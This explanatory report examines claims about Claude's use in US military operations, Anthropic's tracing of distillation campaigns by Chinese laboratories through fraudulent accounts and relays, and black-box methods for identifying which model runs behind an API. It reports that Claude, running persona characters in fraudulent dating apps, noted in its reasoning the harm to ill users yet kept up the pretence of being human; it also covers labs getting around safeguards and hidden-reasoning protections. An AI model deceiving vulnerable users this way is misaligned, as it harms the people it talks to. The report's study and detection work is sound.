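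In September Bloomberg reported that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI had all contributed to the strike, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Some Central Command staff had reportedly relied too heavily on Maven's AI to select targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The reliability of that last claim depends on which records Palantir searched, and the same problem applied to Microsoft's similar statement in May 2025. Bloomberg's findings don't establish Claude's role either, because an old image could have misled a human analyst, a computer-vision program or Claude.

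The AI evaluation startup Vals later gave several models satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025, which showed a wall between the school and the compound, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. This is alarming but is almost no evidence about the strike, because the military can't have been using Opus 5.5. Anthropic's most powerful model in February was Opus 4.6, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. At most, the tests make it more plausible that some version of Claude could make such a mistake.

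### Was either use misuse?

In its coverage of the raid, The Wall Street Journal cited Anthropic's public rules, which forbid using Claude to facilitate violence, develop weapons or conduct surveillance. SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* added that the rules restrict "battlefield management applications". Almost any use of Claude in a bombing raid would therefore break them.

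The public policy didn't govern the Pentagon's use, though. The California court found that the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon had agreed to a version with fewer restrictions, which permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wants a third standard, and on 9 January, six days after the raid, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, but Anthropic never accepted it.

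| Possible use of Claude | Public usage policy | Pentagon partners' terms, January 2026 | "Any lawful use" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed if lawful |
| Suggesting targets for a person to approve | Forbidden | Apparently allowed, but the full terms are unpublished | Allowed if lawful |
| Attacking targets with no human decision | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |
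| Mass surveillance of Americans | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if lawful |

The partners' terms may have contained other bans, since Anthropic offered in the negotiations to drop most of its restrictions and keep only the last two in the table. Gioino wrote that the company also banned "lethal" and "kinetic" uses. If so, any direct part in the raid's gunfire would probably have been a breach. But the court described a ban on lethal *autonomous* warfare, and Gioino may have left out the word "autonomous". RedState listed weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed, but the exceptions that Anthropic publishes for government customers keep the ban on weapons design. Outsiders can't resolve these discrepancies without the contract.

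The Pentagon and Anthropic have both treated the disputed use as permitted. Michael wrote in his memo that the prime contractor's terms "clearly permitted" it, and Amodei had no objection. Agreement between opponents in a lawsuit is usually strong evidence, but it is weaker here because neither had a reason to allege a breach. The Pentagon would have been accusing itself, and Anthropic was trying to keep a customer worth up to $200 million. Still, Michael could find out what the military had done, Anthropic knew the terms, and neither has pointed to a rule that the raid broke. On this evidence, misuse in the raid looks unlikely.

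The war on Iran is harder to judge, because the answer depends on how people used Maven's suggestions. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without human supervision. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that if people decide which of the listed targets to bomb, they provide the supervision that campaigners want. He considered how carefully they check the list a separate question. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned in Bloomberg's article that human approval could become a "rubber stamp".

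US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and had probably prepared some of the strikes in advance. Even if staff barely reviewed the targets they approved, the contract might have allowed it, depending on how it defines a human decision.

Misuse can also mean breaking the law. The UN called the Minab strike a grave violation of humanitarian law. If investigators found that the strike was unlawful and that Claude had helped select the school, this could count as misuse even under the Pentagon's preferred standard. Nobody has published evidence that Claude helped select the school.

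### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be the prompts sent to Claude and its responses during the two operations, which would show whether it was choosing targets or editing reports. The Pentagon or Palantir presumably holds these records, if anyone kept them. Claude Gov's risk scores would reveal much less but might confirm when people used the model, and the Pentagon could probably release them without exposing operational details.

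For Minab, investigators would also need Maven's record of where the school's coordinates came from, who approved the strike and what that person checked. If the coordinates came from an old target list, Claude may have had nothing to do with the error. If Claude proposed them, the approval record would show whether a person really made the decision.

The contract between Anthropic and Palantir would show which rules applied, and Anthropic could release its copy unless secrecy terms prevent it. Any email or note of the conversation between the two executives would show what Anthropic had asked. Outsiders are unlikely to obtain the rest. The Pentagon's own investigators can presumably read the military's records, but they work for the organisation whose conduct is in question.

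## How do developers trace hidden customers in their own traffic?

Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. A developer can see more when requests reach its own servers, but the name on the account may be false. The developer then has to identify the real customer from the text of the requests, the payment details and the network addresses.

Most of the published cases involve distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But a Chinese laboratory that wants Claude's outputs has to get them through someone else, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

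On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation as a violation of "corporate law", a different and more serious charge.

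### Unusual volume and repetition

Developers usually start by looking for traffic that seems odd in bulk. Anthropic gave an approximate version of a typical request, which asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any student might send that request, but Anthropic became suspicious because tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Its classifiers also look for attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning step by step, since that text is especially useful for training another model.

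Timing can help too. In September 2026, three US agencies published a list of warning signs, including accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that reach their usage limits almost immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

Honest customers produce some of the same signs. A company that automates its paperwork may send repetitive requests all night, and eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warned that volume alone can't establish malicious activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one account in 10,000 belongs to a distillation campaign, and that a volume alarm flags 90% of those accounts and 0.1% of honest ones. Among 10,000 accounts, it would flag an average of about ten honest ones and 0.9 that belong to a campaign, so a flagged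 account would have only about an 8% chance of belonging to one.

Operators can also spread their requests across many accounts. In one campaign that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, 5,380 accounts sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Monitoring each account separately would probably have missed the campaign.

### Linking the accounts

Developers therefore look for links between accounts. Anthropic found that the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which suggested that one operator was dividing work among them. In the invented example, suppose a flagged account pays with a card that also appears on accounts the developer has already banned, and that such a match is 100 times as common among campaign accounts as among legitimate ones. The match raises the probability that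 the account belongs to a campaign from 8% to 90%.

Banning accounts can help a developer trace a hidden customer, because accounts that take over the same work straight after a ban probably serve the same customer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese technology company Alibaba reached Claude through a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, and when Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

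Linking accounts often identifies only the relay, though. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February Anthropic described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated requests. If three laboratories use the same relay, its network address alone can't distinguish between them.

### What the senders give away

To trace traffic through a relay to the laboratory behind it, investigators need a detail that only one customer would have sent. Anthropic said in February that it had used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that the metadata of the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. It did not say which details matched. A matching work email address would be nearly conclusive, but a matching job title would be much weaker evidence.

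The case against MiniMax relied on metadata, infrastructure and timing. The traffic matched the company's public product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the traffic switched to it within 24 hours. The roadmap match is useful evidence, but the quick switch is weak evidence of identity because any laboratory distilling Claude would want the latest version.

By September, Anthropic was reporting details that traffic patterns could not show. Employees of Zhipu, a laboratory known abroad as Z.ai, had stopped using Claude Fable and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs. Anthropic did not explain how it knew, but it most likely learned this from the engineers' own conversations with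 Claude, as with the builders of the life-science platform.

Such conversations are good evidence because an engineer who wants help with code has little reason to invent an employer. However, developers can't always read them. Anthropic said that the relays sent some of their traffic through cloud platforms, where the company often has no access to the text.

### A network of dating apps

Reading one exchange at a time can mislead an investigator. In April 2026, Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters run by Claude, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 of these characters and wrote about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

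About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for messages, video calls and follows on social media. They did things Claude couldn't, which helped convince doubtful users that the app was authentic. Users had a limited number of messages and bought coins to get more.

Each exchange looked like ordinary role play. The studio's standing instructions told the characters never to admit to being automated, but the designer of an honest game might also tell a character to stay in role. The fraud was in what the studio told users in its advertising. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed serious illness, but stayed in character.

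Anthropic could see the deception only by combining the conversations with other evidence, such as developer documentation describing how the apps hid features from app store reviewers. The studio's employees also held accounts directly, which may be how Anthropic got that documentation.

Outsiders can check part of this account. Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of several apps, so a researcher could look for the apps and see where they connected. That would support the claim that one operator ran them, but it wouldn't show that Claude wrote the messages. Other AI companies' models suggested replies for the paid workers and produced profile pictures. Those companies have their own records, which would provide independent corroboration if published.

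### Customers who thought they were using Kimi

In September Anthropic extended its distillation allegations to seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
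| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure |

The two columns don't give a growth rate, because Anthropic did not date the February counts and may have improved its detection in between.

Moonshot allegedly sent some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as the work of its Kimi model. This campaign used 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same to selected customers who reached its models through other companies' coding tools.

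These people didn't know they were downstream users of Claude. One of them, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese army, loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building a system for a state-owned enterprise exposed working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Someone using DeepSeek exposed credentials for a Russian government database.

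Some news reports exaggerated the scale of this relaying. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, treated all 23 million Moonshot exchanges and all 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges as user inputs. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, wrote that all seven companies had relayed customers' requests, but Anthropic described live relaying only by Moonshot and DeepSeek. If the ten days Anthropic measured fell between May and July, the relayed requests were about an eighth of Moonshot's average traffic. Moonshot presumably wrote or collected the rest for training.

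Anthropic can see the requests it receives but not what appears on a Kimi user's screen, and it hasn't explained how it knows that users received Claude's answers. A user's next message could show this, for example by correcting a mistake that only Claude's last answer contained. Anthropic probably had some such test, because it reached a different conclusion about Xiaomi. It concluded that Xiaomi had replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data but hadn't shown those customers the results.

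### Resellers that keep the conversations

MiniMax allegedly went further and built its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The relay offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic inferred from this that MiniMax had set up the service to collect exchanges for training.

That is plausible, but a reseller interested only in money might offer the same list, since customers in China can buy Chinese models openly and need a relay only for American ones. The link between the shell company and MiniMax matters more, but Anthropic didn't publish the evidence for it or name the shell company, so outsiders can't look up who owns the company.

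SenseTime's case shows a limit of tracing. Some of its training data came from vendors, who had bought or logged other people's conversations with Claude. Such traffic leads to the intermediary and its ordinary users, and linking accounts would not connect it to SenseTime. Anthropic seems to have found out because SenseTime's staff also used Claude for the work itself.

### Evidence from other companies

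When a laboratory spreads its requests across several suppliers, each supplier sees only some of them. In February Anthropic said that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms, but it didn't name the partners or the cases.

Companies had shared findings of this kind before. Bloomberg reported in January 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that in autumn 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, and that Microsoft had warned OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and cloud host, so it wasn't neutral, but the report came more than a year before Anthropic's first disclosure and so can't be based on it.

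OpenAI later made the accusation itself in a memo to the US House committee on China on 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's post. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reported that the memo described employees getting around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs. The memo is the best support for the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models, though it concerns OpenAI's models and doesn't mention sending customers' requests to Claude.

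In Moonshot's case, the support came later. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The company recorded 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and it linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many of the users had that link or how often the attempts succeeded. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) noted that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to share more "for security reasons".

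In July, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled the company's models. If OpenAI had been looking for any excuse to accuse a rival, it would probably have done so then, so its September statement is a little more credible.

OpenAI's logs are independent of Anthropic's, but its attribution of traffic to Moonshot might not be. American developers share information about distillation, and OpenAI could have recognised Moonshot because suspicious accounts on its service used network addresses that Anthropic had already labelled as Moonshot's. Both companies would then be relying on Anthropic's identification. Neither has said enough for outsiders to rule this out.

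Outside researchers recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in tests in early July, according to Tom's Hardware. The tests show that the kind of extraction Anthropic and OpenAI described was possible, but not who did it. Others have tested the suspected models themselves, though a researcher discussing such findings told The Stack that "there's no proof".

### What Anthropic kept back

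For the distillation cases, Anthropic published totals, dates, descriptions of method and examples of what customers had typed. It did not publish the account details, network addresses or metadata behind the attributions, although it did release technical indicators for the dating apps. It probably had a good reason, since a laboratory that learned which detail had identified it would stop sending that detail. As a result, nobody outside Anthropic and the organisations it has briefed can check the attributions.

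Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" but did not give a probability or say what other explanations it had considered. For instance, a contractor could have collected the data and sold it to a laboratory, or staff could have acted without their managers' knowledge. These explanations seem unlikely for a pipeline that Anthropic says handled millions of exchanges a day at its peak, but they are harder to dismiss for the smaller campaigns.

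Anthropic also had an interest in the result. In February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it has long supported, and its rivals' models compete with Claude on price. But according to the September figures, about 190 million exchanges got past its defences, and a company would not want to exaggerate that to its customers. The campaigns almost certainly happened, but it is less certain who ran them, and Anthropic is the only source for the claim about what Kimi's users saw.

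### What the US agencies added

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew.

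News coverage of the advisory describes the companies' methods in some detail but not the records or intelligence behind the accusations. Some of the evidence may well be Anthropic's, because the company shares technical indicators with the authorities. The officials' wording also resembles Anthropic's. In February, Anthropic wrote of "industrial-scale campaigns" and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, a White House memo alleged industrial-scale distillation through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as ASIS International reported, and NSA later used "industrial-scale" in the advisory's title. Officials who borrowed the phrase may still have had their own evidence, but the resemblance is a reason to ask where their evidence came from.

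Other details suggest that the agencies had information beyond Anthropic's reports. They named StepFun, which Anthropic hadn't accused, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic accused two days later. The claim about the Chinese government's knowledge can't have come from API traffic alone, so it must rest on intelligence or on a general view of how Chinese companies work.

The agencies' accusation adds some evidence against Moonshot and DeepSeek, but it is hard to say how much. If there is an even chance that the agencies simply took Anthropic's word about Moonshot, their advisory can at most double the odds that the accusation against it is true, as with the rival newspaper's story.

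The White House had earlier accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* ("Anthropic discovered 5,380 fictitious accounts"). But Anthropic found that Moonshot had relayed requests mostly to Opus. It also said that only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's unsuccessful attempt, had involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Either the White House had evidence that Anthropic left out, or it named the wrong model.

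In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, citing concern that sensitive data could reach China, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). Because the order was based on that concern, it doesn't corroborate the distillation claims.

### What Moonshot and Beijing have said

Moonshot's denials are narrower than Anthropic's allegations. In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reported in December that Moonshot also told Chinese media the model's improvements came from changes to its architecture. Both statements could be true even if Moonshot sent customers' requests to Claude, which no one had publicly alleged at the time of the July denial.

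In its best-known denial, on 9 September, the Chinese commerce ministry replied to the US agencies that the American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. Anthropic published its account of relaying a day later. The ministry's defence of distillation is fair, since American companies distil their own models too, but it doesn't address false accounts or customers who were never told where their data went.

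### The inquiry by China's internet regulator

On 22 September The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, was investigating the two companies. It cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* reported that officials had interviewed executives and staff at both companies' offices because Beijing feared that military, police and business information had reached the United States. Other outlets repeated the story but relied on The Information, and Stan wrote that her publication had not independently verified it.

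The Chinese regulator's inquiry does not independently confirm Anthropic's report, even though the regulator has no obvious wish to help an American company. The report prompted the inquiry, and a regulator would want to investigate a possible leak of military data whether or not the leak had happened. The regulator summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples Anthropic had given, according to one of The Information's reporters. Dellinger suggested another motive for the inquiry, a gesture of good faith before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

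The inquiry's result would be much better evidence than the inquiry itself. The regulator can question the engineers and presumably inspect the two companies' servers, where logs should show whether Kimi or Claude answered a given customer. A penalty for sending user data abroad would strongly support Anthropic's account, because the regulator has good reason to resist it. Clearing the companies would count for less, because Beijing might not want to admit that police and army users had exposed their work to an American company. By 22 September the regulator had not decided on any penalty and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome seems to have become public by early December 2026.

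## How can outsiders test which model is behind a service?

Anthropic traced its hidden customers through its own server records, which outsiders don't have. A journalist or researcher who suspects that a service runs on someone else's model usually has to rely on black-box tests, sending inputs to the service and studying its outputs.

A reseller may advertise Claude and serve a cheaper model, or a company may advertise its own model and secretly serve Claude, as Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek did with some customers. Researchers have mostly studied the first kind of deception, but their tests also help detect the second, because in both cases the tester compares the service's answers with those of a known model.

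### Asking the model its name

The easiest test is to ask the model what it is, but this is also the weakest test. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found that only a few models gave their own name correctly, and only one gave its exact version. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and SOLAR answered that it was GPT-3. They attributed most such errors to training data generated by other companies' models.

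Newer models also misidentify themselves. *Some models don't identify with their official name* describes a survey that sent 102 models 56 requests each, such as "Who are you?", in English and Chinese. Of these models, 38 named a different model at least once. A version of DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest rate, 77%. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in one answer and named DeepSeek as its maker in another. Few people would take these answers as evidence that Anthropic secretly serves ChatGPT or a DeepSeek model.

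A service can also choose the name its model gives. Most services add a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that the model reads before the user's message. In a July 2026 experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a system prompt that it was Kimi, and it accepted the name in all ten runs. A company that relays requests to Claude could therefore hide this with one line in its system prompt, so a model giving the expected name doesn't prove that the service runs that model.

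### Comparing benchmark scores

A tester can also give the service and the official model the same exam. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) at CISPA, a German information security research centre, did this with unofficial resellers in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These resellers mostly serve users in places where the developers don't sell access.

To find these services, the researchers searched the code published with papers from two AI conferences for requests to unofficial addresses, then searched GitHub for other projects using the same addresses. They found 17 services, which 187 papers had used. They tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model sold by one service.

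The official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, while the three resellers' versions averaged about 37%. All three versions still matched Gemini-2.5-flash on a separate identity test, so customers probably got the model they had ordered. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have switched off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. The study therefore doesn't show resellers swapping in a cheaper model, although *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* used the MedQA result to illustrate that practice.

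The three resellers' results were also strangely alike. Each gave the same answer as the official model on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the MedQA questions. The cause is unknown, but all three may have bought from the same supplier, which would make them one source rather than three.

Benchmarks can also miss a real swap. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A tester who used only GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, would probably not have noticed, because the genuine models score almost the same on it, at 44.61% and 42.93%. They differ more on AIME, a harder mathematics test, where they score 14.44% and 3.33%.

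### Matching answers to known models

LLMmap, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built in 2024, identifies a model by its habits. It works in four steps:

1. The tester sends the service eight fixed queries. They include a question about who created the model, a harmful request, an ethical question and text that mixes languages. Models differ in how they refuse, for example, and a system prompt seldom changes the wording of a refusal.
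2. Another program turns each query and answer into a list of numbers that represents its content and style.
3. A small neural network combines the eight lists into one fingerprint. Its makers trained it on simulated services with many different system prompts and settings, so that it learned to ignore those differences.
4. The tool compares the fingerprint with those of known models and reports the nearest.

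In 2024, the fingerprinting tool LLMmap could tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy. To cover a new model, a tester adds its fingerprint to the database and doesn't need to retrain the tool.

When CISPA ran this test, 11 of the 24 resellers' endpoints failed. Some of those results look doubtful, though. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model, yet scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. A model that small should have done far worse, as Qwen2.5-7B did. Either the match was wrong or the resellers sent only some requests to the small model.

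Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on six services they had set up themselves, three of them honest. It was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. The test was probably easier than real use, because they had chosen substitutes that resembled those LLMmap had found at the resellers.

Other researchers have had worse results with LLMmap on a harder task. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to identify which known model a modified one had come from, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first in only 5 of 22 cases.

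### Comparing two sets of outputs

LLMmap needs the true model, or something close to it, in its database. Model Equality Testing (MET) doesn't, because it asks only whether a service's answers could have come from one particular model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a genuine copy of a model and the same number from the service. They then measured how similar the answers were by lining up two answers to the same prompt and counting the positions at which they had the same character. From these counts they calculated a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

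discrepancy = average match within the genuine set + average match within the service's set − 2 × average match between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers match as well between the sets as within them, and the discrepancy is close to zero. In an invented example, genuine answers match each other in 12 positions on average, the service's answers match each other in 14, and a genuine answer matches one from the service in 10. The discrepancy is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6.

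To find out whether a discrepancy of 6 is large, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate the discrepancy, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a discrepancy of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the service's answers differ from the genuine model's.

In simulations, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against changes such as compressing or watermarking a model. It detected every swap to a different model except between close relatives in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three in four. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints that sold Llama models, and it flagged 11. Each test cost under $1.

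A flag shows only that an endpoint's answers differ from the original model's. Some Llama endpoints differed from Meta's original as much as a different model would have, and the cause could have been compression, unusual settings or a swapped model. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and said they had shared nothing with the companies before publication.

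### Tests from 2026

Both of the 2024 tools struggle with ordinary differences between services, such as a different system prompt. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, compared them with a new test of their own on services whose model they knew:

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged, plain settings | Honest services wrongly flagged, varied settings | Substitutions caught, varied settings |
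|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| MET | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

MET is designed to detect changes in a model's answers, and a new system prompt does change them, so MET's 29 false alarms are less serious than they look. But they make it a poor basis for accusing anyone of swapping models.

KBF uses questions about obscure facts with numerical answers. The tester asks the official model many of these questions under slightly different settings and keeps the ones it always answers the same way, even if the answer is wrong. The tester then asks the official model the kept questions again to measure how often its answers change, and asks the service the same questions. If the service's answers differ from the original ones significantly more often than the official model's do, the test flags the service. Claude Opus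 4.6's answers differed on 4.3% of questions. One reseller's version also differed on 4.3%, and another's on 47.9%.

KBF caught all 155 substitutions that a reseller might plausibly make, such as swapping a model for a cheaper one. Its inventors chose the test conditions, so other tools might do better in a comparison run by someone else. KBF raised no false alarms in 44 trials on honest services, including 28 from a later round, but so few trials are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

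In a field trial, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints at six resellers. Six of the seven claimed to be Claude, and two of those six were close to the threshold. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, KBF flagged the cheaper version on five and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues had found that price didn't predict how much accuracy a reseller's model lost, but they compared prices across resellers and models, not two versions from one reseller. Fang and colleagues say that further independent evidence is needed to establish the cause of a flag.

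Swaps are harder to catch if a reseller substitutes another model for only one request in ten. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this. The tester runs a genuine copy of the claimed model and measures how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Unusual but legitimate settings make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test corrects for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with what legitimate settings produce.

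With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When a tenth of the answers came from another model, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, whereas MET never detected a swap of that size in the same trials. But API-TAIL also detected nothing in one setting where the substitute was the previous version of the same model. Because it requires the claimed model's weights, Anthropic and OpenAI could use it to check for Claude or GPT, but outsiders can't.

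### When a model calls itself Claude

In July 2026, users reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. On 17 July, researchers asked it ten times who it was, without a system prompt, and four answers named Claude. On 20 July, all ten answers named Kimi, and none of 40 answers across several versions of the test named Claude.

One explanation is that some of the answers came from Claude. According to 24tv.ua's *Афера десятилетия* ("The scam of the decade"), the ten days for which Anthropic counted Moonshot's relayed requests were in July. The change by 20 July could mean that Moonshot had stopped relaying requests or had moved the researchers' requests elsewhere. The researchers suspected that Moonshot had only corrected the name on its servers.

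Alternatively, Moonshot may have trained Kimi on Claude's answers, including some in which Claude gave its name. Anthropic had accused it of this in February. Or Kimi may have picked up the name from the web, which has many conversations with Claude. A model with little about its own name in its training data may adopt the name of the assistant that appears there most, which is probably why Claude sometimes calls itself ChatGPT in Chinese.

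Two results suggest that the answers weren't relayed. In scenarios that tempted the model to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduced 88% of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", while Kimi did so in only 11%. This comparison is weak evidence, because Moonshot allegedly relayed mostly to Opus, which may write differently. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also supplied the opening words of Kimi's reply and let the model continue. Kimi produced dated version labels such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which real Claude models never use about themselves. The labels probably came from Kimi's training data, but they are common in code on the web, so they don't show that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers.

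The absence of the name means little too, since a laboratory that trains on Claude's answers can replace "Claude" with its own model's name by a simple search. Other observations would do more to separate the explanations:

| Observation | Service relays to Claude | Model trained on Claude's answers | Model absorbed web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sometimes calls itself Claude | Possible | Possible | Possible |
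| It still does so when the tester runs its downloaded weights | No | Possible | Possible |
| It repeats Claude's wrong answers to obscure questions | Nearly always | Perhaps often | Seldom |
| Its habits change on the day the relay switches to a new Claude version | Yes | No | No |

The third row depends on KBF's method. In trials with four models, each model repeated its own answers 84–93% of the time and matched another model's answers 44–79% of the time. A service that matched Claude's answers 90% of the time would very likely be serving Claude. Nobody seems to have measured the match rate for a model trained on Claude's answers, which might fall between those two ranges.

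With the developer's help, a tester could check whether a service relayed a particular request to the developer's model. The tester would send the service a long random phrase, and the developer would search its logs for it. Finding the phrase would be almost conclusive evidence of relaying, but not finding it would be much weaker evidence against relaying, because the relay might use accounts with zero data retention.

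Testers also have to reach the service in the same way as the affected customers. DeepSeek's alleged relaying affected only some users of other companies' coding tools, so someone who tested DeepSeek's own API in July 2026 would probably have reached its own model and could have wrongly cleared the company. Even if some of a tester's requests had been relayed, the test might have missed it, because KBF detected swaps 95% of the time only when a service swapped the model for at least 15% to 55% of requests, depending on the models.

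### Watermarks that survive training

A developer can also mark its model's text in advance. In a common scheme, each word determines a random-looking set of favoured words for the next position, and the model picks those words slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the secret key can count the favoured words. If half the vocabulary is favoured, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A count of 130 would almost never happen by chance.

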